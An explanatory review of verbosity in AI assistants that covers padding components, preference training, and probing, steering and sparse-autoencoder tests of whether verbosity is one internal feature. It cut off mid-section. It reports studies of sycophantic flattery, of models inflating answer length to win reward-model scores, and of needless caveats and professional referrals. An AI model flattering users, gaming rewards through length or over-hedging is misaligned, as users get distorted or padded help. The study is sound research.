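# Verbosity in AI assistants: one internal feature or a bundle of hedging, elaboration, caveats and formatting

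## What is verbosity, and what can a padded answer contain?

An AI assistant's answer is verbose when it is longer than the question requires. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train partly on human judgments of which answers are better. Users have long complained that a simple question can bring back several paragraphs. The extra material can be a warning, a repeat of the question, side facts, headings or an offer of further help. It is an open question whether these habits share one internal cause, so that a single adjustment inside the model would reduce them all, or whether a model represents each of them separately. This matters for making answers shorter, because a single adjustment might also remove warnings that some users need.

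### Length, verbosity and useful detail

Length is a count of words, characters or tokens. Verbosity is a comparison, and it needs a second term: an answer that would have been enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supply that second term by hand. For 304 short English prompts they wrote the briefest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and dropped or rewrote prompts on which their reviewers kept disagreeing. They then scored each assistant by its excess:

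YapScore = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the number of characters in the assistant's answer and B is the number in the brief one. If asked for the largest planet in the solar system, an assistant that answers only "Jupiter" scores zero. One that adds the planet's diameter, a bulleted comparison with Earth and a closing summary can score several hundred, even if every added fact is true.

This works well for questions with one short answer, but less well for requests for advice or explanation, where reasonable people disagree about how much is enough. Useful detail is the part of the extra length that a given reader would miss if it were removed, and indiscriminate cutting can remove it along with the padding. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that uses signals of a model's uncertainty to stop its answer early. The method cut tokens by 47.6% across three small open models, but the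 experiments also showed that an answer can end tidily and look complete while leaving out information that the user requested.

A shorter answer is not always easier to read. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of stock habits in AI prose, cite a user who found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denser and harder to read than its predecessors. That is one person's impression, but it shows why a word count can't measure reading effort. Verbosity concerns the answer the user sees, but Wu and colleagues warn that reported token totals can also include the reasoning that many models write out beforehand.

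### The six components

A component is one kind of material that can lengthen an answer. Most complaints about verbosity concern six components: hedging, safety caveats, restatement, elaboration, formatting and filler.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or signals doubt about it, such as "may" or "it depends". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) divides hedging phrases into subjective ones, which attribute the doubt to the speaker ("My knowledge on this subject is limited"), and universal ones, which attribute it to the general state of knowledge. Many hedges are a single word, so an answer can hedge in every sentence and still be short.

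A safety caveat is a warning, disclaimer or referral to a professional. Whether it counts as padding depends on the reader. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith advise against training a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when the referral does not serve the person. They also reject a "hedge-everything" style of help.

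Restatement repeats or paraphrases the user's question before answering it. Elaboration adds detail, examples or side points, and is probably the most likely of the six to contain something the reader wanted. Formatting means headings, lists, tables and bold type. Filler, such as praise for the question or a closing offer of more help, carries no information.

These components overlap. "Rice left out overnight could make you ill" is a safety caveat, and the word "could" inside it is a hedge. A heading that repeats the question is both formatting and restatement, and a bulleted list of examples is both formatting and elaboration. "It is important to note that" is filler because it has no content of its own, but it so often introduces a caveat that the two will appear together in any count. These overlaps complicate annotation. They also make components that share words look correlated in any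 measurement that starts from text, and a researcher could mistake that correlation for a common representation inside the model.

### A worked example

A sufficient answer to the invented question "How do I freeze cooked rice?" takes 15 words: "Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag, freeze it, and eat within a month." A padded answer of 100 words can contain the same 15. The table below splits such an answer into spans, in order, and gives the main label and word count for each.

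| Span of the padded answer | Component | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Great question! I'd be happy to help. | Filler | 7 |
| You want to know how to freeze cooked rice at home. | Restatement | 11 |
| How to Freeze Cooked Rice | Formatting (a heading) | 5 |
| **Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag, freeze it, and eat within a month.** | The answer itself | 15 |
| Flat bags thaw faster than tubs. | Elaboration | 6 |
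| Thawed rice also makes good fried rice, a popular dish across East and Southeast Asia. | Elaboration | 15 |
| Results may vary somewhat depending on the type of rice. | Hedging | 10 |
| Badly stored rice could possibly make you ill, so if you are unsure, consult a food safety professional. | Safety caveat | 18 |
| I hope this helps! Let me know if you have any other questions. | Filler | 13 |

Elaboration takes up 21 words and filler 20, so each is longer than the answer. The excess over the 15-word version is 85 words. But someone about to freeze rice may well find the tip about flat bags useful, and if the tip isn't counted as padding, the excess falls to 79 words.

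Two spans fit a second label: "could possibly" is a hedge inside a caveat, and the heading restates the question. Counting both labels raises hedging to 12 words and restatement to 16, so the labels add up to 107 words for a 100-word answer. Word counts understate formatting, because the bold type changes how the answer looks without adding words. Borisov and colleagues likewise leave markup characters out of their score, so they count the words of a heading but not the symbols that make it one.

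### Verbosity compensation

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, made an early attempt to sort padding into types. They use the term "verbosity compensation" for wording that could be compressed without losing information, when the model had been told to be concise. They compare this to a person who is unsure of an answer and talks around it. They tested 14 models on five sets of questions, keeping only questions whose reference answer had three words or fewer. The prompt asked for a single phrase and then for three words. Any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose.

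By this rule, about a third of the replies were verbose. The rate was 13.6% for Llama-3-70B, the lowest of the 14 models, 29.4% for GPT-4o, and more than half for Mixtral-8x7B. (The average printed for Mistral-7B, 74.19%, must be an error, since none of that model's five scores exceeds 64%.) The abstract of the earlier version gives 50.40% for GPT-4, but that is GPT-4o's rate on only one of the five datasets, which consists of questions about books and film scripts. The abstract of the published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), omits the figure.

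Zhang and colleagues identified five types of verbosity by reading verbose replies that were not fully correct, from six combinations of model and dataset.

| Type | Question (reference answer) | Model's reply | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Size of a dataset (3029) | It is very large | Hedging, loosely |
| Repeating the question | Which plant genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? (Dracula) | Pistacia has more species | Restatement |
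| Enumerating | Costumes that teenagers in a story must wear (bunny costumes) | Pig, donkey, rabbit | None |
| Verbose detail | Fastest 40-yard dash in the NFL (Jakeem Grant) | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Elaboration |
| Verbose format | Types of activities in a story (alleged phenomena) | Disappearances folklore, in quotation marks | Formatting |

The examples show how strict the threshold is. A four-word reply is much shorter than a padded 100-word answer, and it has no room for a safety caveat or a closing offer, which may be why neither appears among the types. Enumeration has no counterpart among the six components. It hedges without any hedging word, by listing several candidates instead of one guess.

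The mix of types changed with the task. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, 68% of the labelled Gemini 1.5 Flash replies repeated the question. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, Gemini's most common type was enumeration, at 48%, while Llama-3-70B's was added detail, at 33%. The researchers labelled replies from only the six pairings, so rates by type aren't available for all 14 models. Gemini's change between tasks is hard to explain by a fixed recipe for long answers, but it is compatible with a general tendency to lengthen answers in ways that depend on the question.

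Verbose replies were also worse on average. Their recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply, was about 12 percentage points lower than that of concise replies. The gap reached 27.6 points for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, though verbose replies had higher recall in a few pairings of model and dataset.

Evidence linking verbosity to uncertainty comes from four models. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in three open models by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words, and in one closed model by how much repeated answers to the same question differed. In all four, uncertainty rose with the length of the reply, sharply at around three tokens. The probabilities of the first token suggest how uncertainty could lengthen a reply. Asked for the average sentence length in a dataset (15.5), Llama-3-8B gave the token "Average" a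 probability of 48% and the token "15" only 18%, and it answered "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". No informative token had a high probability, so the model began with a safe one, and grammar then required more words. On a question the same model answered concisely and correctly, the first token of the right answer had a probability of 98%.

This evidence comes from text and output probabilities, not from the model's internal activity. The study's design also cannot show whether uncertainty causes the extra words or hard questions cause both.

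### What later work has added

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that longer assistant answers were associated with worse performance on five of six multi-turn tasks, and hypothesizes that long answers contain more assumptions, which then confuse later turns. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote longer responses to harder mathematics problems, and that smaller models used more words of doubt as their uncertainty grew. Models in one family wrote "perhaps" much more often under uncertainty, while models in other families hardly did, which the paper attributes to training data. Both findings concern text, and the second concerns written-out reasoning, where expressing doubt may serve a purpose that it doesn't serve in a final answer.

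Uncertainty cannot fully explain padding, however. Borisov and colleagues chose factual questions and one-line coding tasks that almost any current assistant gets right, and many of the 76 assistants they tested still padded their answers. Some also wrote at length in reply to a row of dots, where the only thing to be uncertain about was what the user wanted. Borisov and colleagues think the assistants have learned to offer substantive help by default, which seems the better explanation for such prompts.

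Their results are also evidence against treating verbosity as one quantity, at least in text. GLM-4.7 exceeded the brief answer by a median of 138.5 characters on empty or ambiguous prompts and by 2 on coding prompts. GPT-4.1-mini showed nearly the reverse pattern, with medians of 30 and 155. The two models' overall scores were similar, at 66 and 76. Because the benchmark categorizes prompts but doesn't label the padding, it offers only indirect evidence about the components of verbosity. Still, the excess on coding prompts came largely from headings, explanation and duplicated code, and the excess on ambiguous prompts came largely from unrequested content.

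In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) give the best estimates of how much of an answer each kind of content takes up. Two of them labelled spans of text in 500 answers from ten models to mostly factual questions. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant material 18%, explanation 11.5% and conversational phrases 5.2%, which leaves only a few percent for redundancy. On these figures, answers contain much more elaboration than filler. But the scheme has no category for hedges, caveats or formatting, and much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama-3 families, whose answers in the study often ran to hundreds of tokens. The proportions may well be different in today's assistants. In this sample, the newer models tended to give more additional information and explanation than the older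 ones.

Poddar and colleagues agreed reasonably well on such labels when they both marked the first 50 answers (an F-measure of 0.764, where 1 is perfect), and they disagreed mostly over redundancy. Labelling proved harder in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), which used the definitions of 19 experts to build a scheme that separates information density, relevance, repetition and verbosity. Three professional copy-editors applied the scheme to news articles and short answers. They largely highlighted the same passages, with between 64% and 80% of one editor's spans overlapping with another's, but agreed much less on how to label them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.55 for density, 0.24 for the group that included verbosity, and 0.15 for the group covering repetition and stock templates. Readers can apparently identify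 a bad sentence more reliably than they can say what is wrong with it, so any study that trains a detector for one component has to rely on noisy labels.

The review by Wu and colleagues, current to October 2026, groups preambles, headings, caveats and restatements under "excessive elaboration" and puts praise and stock openings in separate categories. It also finds that few comparable measurements exist for the newest models. So there is no agreed scheme for classifying padding and no up-to-date breakdown by component.

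### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in further stages, any of which can introduce padding.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. People (or another model) write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers, token by token. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, including their length and layout.

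Preference training comes next. It pushes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

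P(y₁ over y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The assistant then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is the reward minus a penalty:

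R(x, y) − λ · KL

The KL term measures how far the assistant's probabilities have drifted from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that drift counts. Without this term, the assistant could end up producing strange text that scores well. Writing longer answers is an easier way to get a high score, and Singhal and colleagues found that length accounts for much of the measured gain from this kind of training.

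Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant straight on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π is the probability that the assistant in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the starting model holds the assistant back. In words, training makes the preferred answer more likely than it used to be, relative to the rejected one.

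In both methods, the label applies to the whole answer. If a judge prefers the 100-word reply about rice to the 15-word one, the reason may be the tip about flat bags, the bold type or the warning, but the label is the same in each case. Training can therefore reinforce padding that didn't influence the judge if it regularly appears alongside padding that did.

### Activations, directions, probes, steering and SAEs

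As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These numbers are called activations, and each list is a point x in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies. If the vector v points along that line, the dot product v · x gives the current activation's position on it.

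Researchers can train a linear probe to find such a direction from labelled examples. They collect activations x from answers with and without a safety caveat, for example, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new examples, this shows that a simple rule can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. A probe for caveats may also be detecting length if the answers with caveats were longer.

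Steering tests for an effect. During generation the researcher replaces x with

x′ = x + αv

and watches the output. The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. The steering vector v can come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it. If adding v brings more caveats, the direction affects caveats. It may affect other things too, and a change in one component caused by an intervention aimed at another is an off-target effect.

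Probes and steering both need a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds a list of candidate properties from the activations themselves. It has two halves:

encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds constants b and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function) to produce a long list f. The decoder uses a second matrix D and constants c to turn f into x̂, an approximation of x. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x while keeping nearly all entries of f at zero, so only a few entries are used to approximate each activation. Each entry is an SAE feature, and its column in D is a direction that a researcher can also use for steering. After training, someone labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing a short description, which can be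 wrong.

Some studies train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a finished piece of text and are often computed by a different model from the one that wrote it. A "closing offer" feature from such an SAE describes a pattern in the assistant's answers, but it isn't evidence of how the assistant represents a closing offer internally.

### Three hypotheses

Let c₁ to c₆ stand for how strongly a model's internal state at a given moment favours each of the six components. These values could relate in three broad ways.

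Under the one-axis hypothesis, a single quantity z drives all the components, so each cᵢ equals aᵢz, where aᵢ is a fixed positive weight. Steering along the direction for z would add the heading, the warning and the closing offer to the answer about rice together, and changing z could not remove just one of them.

Under the hypothesis of independent features, each cᵢ equals its own quantity uᵢ, and these quantities vary separately. Suppressing the warning would then leave the heading unchanged. Components could still occur together in text, because some questions need several of them or because preference training happened to strengthen several at once.

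The shared-factor hypothesis combines the two as cᵢ = aᵢz + uᵢ, where z is a common cause that moves the components together, aᵢ is its weight on each component, and uᵢ is each component's own variation. The common cause might be an internal estimate of how long the answer should be, or a general default towards thoroughness. The first hypothesis is the limiting case where every uᵢ is zero, and the second is the one where every aᵢ is zero. Many intermediate cases are possible because the weights can differ. For example, z could affect elaboration a great deal and hedging hardly at all.

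## How could one tell a single verbosity axis from several separate features?

Lists, hedges and caveats could appear together in answers under any of the three hypotheses, so researchers have to look inside the model or intervene on it to distinguish between them. The hypotheses predict different results for each of four tests.

| Test | One axis | Independent features | Shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
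| Train a probe on one component in answers of equal length, then try it on another component | It works about as well | It does no better than chance | It works, but less well |
| Compare the directions for two components | Nearly the same line | Nearly at right angles | Somewhere in between |
| Steer one component and measure all of them | All move, in fixed proportions | Only the steered one moves | All move, the steered one most for its size |
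| Remove one component during training | The others shrink with it | The others stay | The others may shrink in part |

### Reading a component at equal length

If a probe for safety caveats is actually detecting length, it will seem to work on lists and closing offers too, as though they all shared a direction. Comparing answers of equal length avoids this problem. For the question about freezing rice, one could compare an answer that includes the 18-word food safety warning with one that has 18 words of storage advice instead.

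Testing whether a probe trained on one behavior also detects another is more informative than training a probe to tell the two apart. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with or flattery of the user: giving way on a fact and giving way on an opinion. A probe could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly in both models studied, yet in one of those models they shared nearly the same direction. Conversations about facts differ from conversations about opinions in many ways, and a probe can use any of those differences to separate them. In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe to detect giving way on facts, then checks whether it also detects giving way on opinions.

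Baez and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words of the replies, without any activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B, against 0.98 for the probe, so the probe may have been relying on wording. Hedges are easy to spot from words such as "may", so a probe for hedging needs the same comparison.

### Angles between directions

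The usual measure of the angle between two directions u and v is the cosine, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2-7B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so 0.3 is not negligible. Cosines between style directions are often larger than that in magnitude. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several traits at once, reports a cosine of −0.45 between concise and expert tones at one layer, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic ones.

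The cosine between two vectors depends heavily on the prompts used to compute them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis posted in February 2026, computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt and found cosines between styles ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of the spread probably arose because some prompts already contained the answer and others stopped just before it. A cosine of 0.07 between a hedging vector and a caveat vector would therefore be weak evidence that the two are separate features, unless two hedging vectors computed from different prompts had a much higher cosine.

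Overlapping examples cause the opposite error. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but hardly any of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic. Making the two vectors perpendicular made the results clearer but did not supply the missing examples. Caveats and hedges carry the same risk because many warnings contain "could".

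The angle between two directions is also a weak predictor of how steering along one will affect the other trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness moved carelessness, a correlated trait, only 18% as much as it moved nervousness. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured thousands of such cross-effects, and the similarity of the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in them.

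### Why a vector that lengthens answers does not prove a single axis

A researcher can subtract the average activations for terse answers from the average for verbose ones and steer with the result. If the answers then grow longer and gain lists, hedges and caveats together, the vector could be a single verbosity axis, but a model with entirely separate features would behave the same way.

Suppose each component i has its own unit direction dᵢ, and an activation is a background x₀ plus some amount cᵢ of each:

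x = x₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₆d₆

If the verbose and terse answers cover the same questions, the background cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a weighted sum of the component directions:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

Each weight wᵢ is the average of cᵢ in the verbose answers minus its average in the terse ones. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for lists, 0.3 each for hedges and caveats, and zero for the rest, with all the directions at right angles. The length of v is then √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.906. Its cosine is 0.8/0.906 = 0.88 with lists and 0.3/0.906 = 0.33 with both hedges and caveats.

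Its angles make v look like a list vector, but adding αv to the activations changes lists by 0.8α and hedges and caveats by 0.3α each, so all three rise or fall together. The three features are still independent by construction. Steering with the direction for lists alone would show this, because it would change only lists.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect mixed vectors to work. In a 2023 blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose argued that the difference in averages is the best direction for editing a concept in the worst case, when nobody knows exactly how the model encodes it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain why earlier researchers could steer sycophancy as a whole. A vector built from a mixture of behaviours still overlaps with each of them.

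### Steering one component and measuring the rest

A better experiment would be to build a separate vector for each component and measure how each vector affects every component. The table below uses invented figures to show the results each hypothesis could produce. Each figure is the change in the number of words belonging to a component per 100 words of answer.

| Hypothesis | Component steered | Lists | Hedges | Caveats |
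|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | Lists | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| One axis | Hedges | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| One axis | Caveats | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| Independent features | Lists | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent features | Hedges | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Independent features | Caveats | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Shared factor | Lists | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Shared factor | Hedges | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| Shared factor | Caveats | +5 | +2 | +6 |

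Under all three hypotheses, steering lists adds 10 words of lists, steering hedges adds 4 words of hedges and steering caveats adds 6 words of caveats. Measuring only the steered component therefore cannot distinguish the hypotheses. With one axis, every vector points along the same line, so the rows are identical, or proportional if the vectors differ in strength. With a shared factor, the common cause z adds 5 words of lists, 2 of hedges and 3 of caveats in every row, and the steered component gains the same amount again from its own direction. A similar table showing how steering headings, bullets or bold type affects the other two would help show whether formatting is itself one component.

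The table uses rates because a longer answer has room for more of every feature. If a list vector stretches an answer from 100 words to 300 and the hedges rise from two to six, the count triples but the rate stays at two per 100 words. Rates are misleading, though, for anything that occurs once per answer. The rate for a single closing offer falls from 1 per 100 words to 0.33 when the answer triples in length, even though each answer still has one offer.

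Comparing answers of matched length avoids that problem but creates another. In a 100-word answer, 20 more words of lists leave 20 fewer for everything else, so increases in features other than the targeted one can look like decreases. Matching lengths also hides the shared factor if that factor is an internal estimate of how long the answer should be. Work on decoding answer length could reveal such an estimate. It is safest to report counts, rates and matched comparisons together.

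Ong and colleagues measured a large table of this kind. They defined 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, giving examples and disclosing uncertainty, and built a vector for each in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied these vectors at five strengths while the models answered 96 prompts, and another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. In between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs, steering one behaviour had a significant side effect on the other.

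One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's table. It ran from terse answers to elaborate ones with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions. This is good evidence for a common factor, at least under steering. But 43% to 50% of the significant side effects lay mostly outside the pattern, and a single axis cannot explain those. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so these behaviours vary much more independently of each other in ordinary text.

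Length does not fully explain the pattern either. After Ong and colleagues adjusted each score for its usual relation to answer length, the single axis still accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance. However, vectors that lengthened answers more also tended to have larger effects along this axis, with correlations of about 0.93.

Some effects fit none of the three hypotheses as written. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. A common cause with positive weights cannot produce such a pair, and independent features would produce no cross-effect. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The 67 behaviours also correspond only loosely to the six components. None covers filler or restating the question, and the formatting behaviour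 concerns obeying the user's instructions. A model assigned the scores, and the one human rater, an author, closely matched its ordering on only four of 15 behaviours.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

If a steering vector barely changes the behaviour it targets, finding no change in other behaviours is weak evidence that the features are separate. Braun tested how well vectors shift their targets in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions, each aimed at one behaviour and answered with a single word or letter. Each vector was built from 250 pairs of examples and tested on 500 new questions. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but on about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

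Steering vectors worked more reliably when the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, because their average then described most of them well. They also worked more reliably when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along the vector. Braun takes the absence of both properties as a sign that a single line describes the behaviour poorly.

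In the datasets where steering worked poorly, other directions in the same activations could still separate the two groups. So a probe may detect caveats even when the steering vector for caveats fails. None of the seven prompt styles was clearly better than the others, which suggests that rewriting the prompts would not fix the problem. However, the tests used one-word answers, and the rate of reversals may differ for whole paragraphs.

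The method used to build a steering vector can also change its side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects, compared two ways of building a vector to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One also reduced a second kind of hallucination, while the other made it worse. An off-target effect that appears with only one method may therefore be caused by that method.

### Removing one component during training

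Steering pushes a trained model in directions it may rarely take by itself, so a researcher would have to change the training to find out which habits develop together. One could take preference pairs, replace every caveat with neutral text of the same length, train one copy of the model on the edited pairs and another on the originals, and compare the two models on all six components. Deleting the caveats instead would also shorten the answers and teach the model something about length.

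If the edited pairs still reward lists and verbosity is a single axis, caveats should grow anyway, because training can add lists only by raising the one quantity that drives all the features. If the features are independent, caveats should stay near their starting level.

A harsher test penalizes caveats directly during training. If verbosity is a single axis, lists and hedges should shrink too. If they don't, that counts against a single axis, but it does not rule out a shared factor, since it may have been easier to suppress the variation specific to caveats than to change that factor.

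### Why counting SAE features does not settle it

Counting the verbosity features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the activations is not a reliable test, because the count depends on the SAE's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses a known example in which one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which widening an SAE keeps refining its categories until, in the limit, every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. A wide SAE could therefore have separate features for medical, legal and food-safety disclaimers even if the model handled them all in the same way.

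Wide SAEs also show absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. A feature for American cities may not activate on "Detroit" because a feature specific to Detroit activates instead. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rose with width.

Narrow SAEs make the opposite error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features blends concepts that tend to occur together. (Their term "feature hedging" is unrelated to hedges in an answer.) The blending is caused by the part of training that rewards a close match between the activation and its reconstruction.

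One of their toy cases, with invented labels, shows the mechanism. Suppose a model has one direction for warnings and another, at right angles, for referrals to a professional. Each has strength 1 when active. Warnings occur alone in 30% of activations and with a referral in 10%, and referrals never occur alone. If an SAE's only feature pointed exactly at warnings, it would miss the referral in 10% of activations, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the feature about 17 degrees towards referrals lowers the error to about 0.07, so training favours the blend. Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on active features does not remove this kind of blending.

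They then looked for blending in real models, mainly Gemma-2-2b. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features, added 64 new features to each, and continued training with and without the additions. Any parts of other concepts blended into the old features should have moved into the new ones, while unblended features should have stayed the same. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, and it did not reach zero even at the largest size.

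In one case, researchers added a single feature, which came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most to it represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used in links to stylesheets.

A single "long answer" feature in a narrow SAE might combine lists and caveats, and twenty disclaimer features in a wide SAE might all be parts of one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also found that SAEs with different random initial values learn different sets of features. Researchers can still use SAE features as candidate steering vectors and measure their effects on each component of verbosity.

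### A model from research on sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues applied most of these tests to sycophancy. They compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions, and only those that the model answered correctly without prompting. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, so neither predicted the other. A verbosity study could do the same by writing each answer in eight versions of equal length, one for each combination of including or omitting lists, hedges and caveats.

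In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. A study of only one layer could have reported either one agreement feature or two, depending on the layer.

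Steering also separated the behaviours fairly well. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
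| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Most off-target effects were small, although in Llama the praise vector moved another behaviour a fifth as much as it moved praise. The separation was weaker on harder questions drawn from common misconceptions, where the vector for false agreement moved its target 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations, and in the later layers only that behaviour became undetectable. They did this in a finished model, so the result does not show what would happen if training left the behaviour out.

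Praise of the user is also a kind of padding, so these results show that one form of padding can have a direction separate from the one for agreement. They do not show how that direction relates to the directions for hedges or lists.

Baez and colleagues found that whether factual and opinion sycophancy share one axis can depend on the model. They balanced the average length of their examples and tested whether vectors and probes for one kind worked on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each changed the other kind of sycophancy about as much as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and a probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.61 on opinion sycophancy, against 0.92 for a probe trained on opinions. The factual vector moved opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, while the opinion vector moved it by 59.

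Adjusting two vectors separately let Baez and colleagues lower Llama's sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions. With one combined vector, they could only reach 11% and 14% before too many replies became unclear.

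## Do models represent how long an answer will be?

If a single cause makes answers longer and also adds lists, caveats and side facts, an obvious candidate is the model's internal estimate of the answer's length. There is good evidence that open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters form this estimate before they write the first word, and weaker evidence that it helps set the length. There is very little evidence about what kind of content the extra words add.

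Forecasting answer length is useful to engineers because a server that handles many requests can cut waiting times by putting short answers ahead of long ones. *OUTLETS* (2026), a paper on length forecasting, describes three approaches: asking the model to state its length in advance, training a separate predictor, and reading the model's own activations. Much of the earlier work on activations used nonlinear predictors, which can compute the length from other information even if the activations don't represent it directly.

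### Total length, read at the end of the prompt

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a linear probe is enough, since such a probe can compute little on its own. The study used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. Two of the datasets, Count and Countdown, fix the answer's length by telling the model to count up or down between 0 and a given number. The other five are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), OpenThoughts-1k (problems that need long reasoning) and TriviaQA (trivia).

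Their total-length probe predicts T, the number of tokens in the coming answer, from the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. They compared its average error with that of always guessing the median length of the test answers. No other constant guess has a lower average error on those answers, so a probe with a lower error must be using information about the individual prompt.

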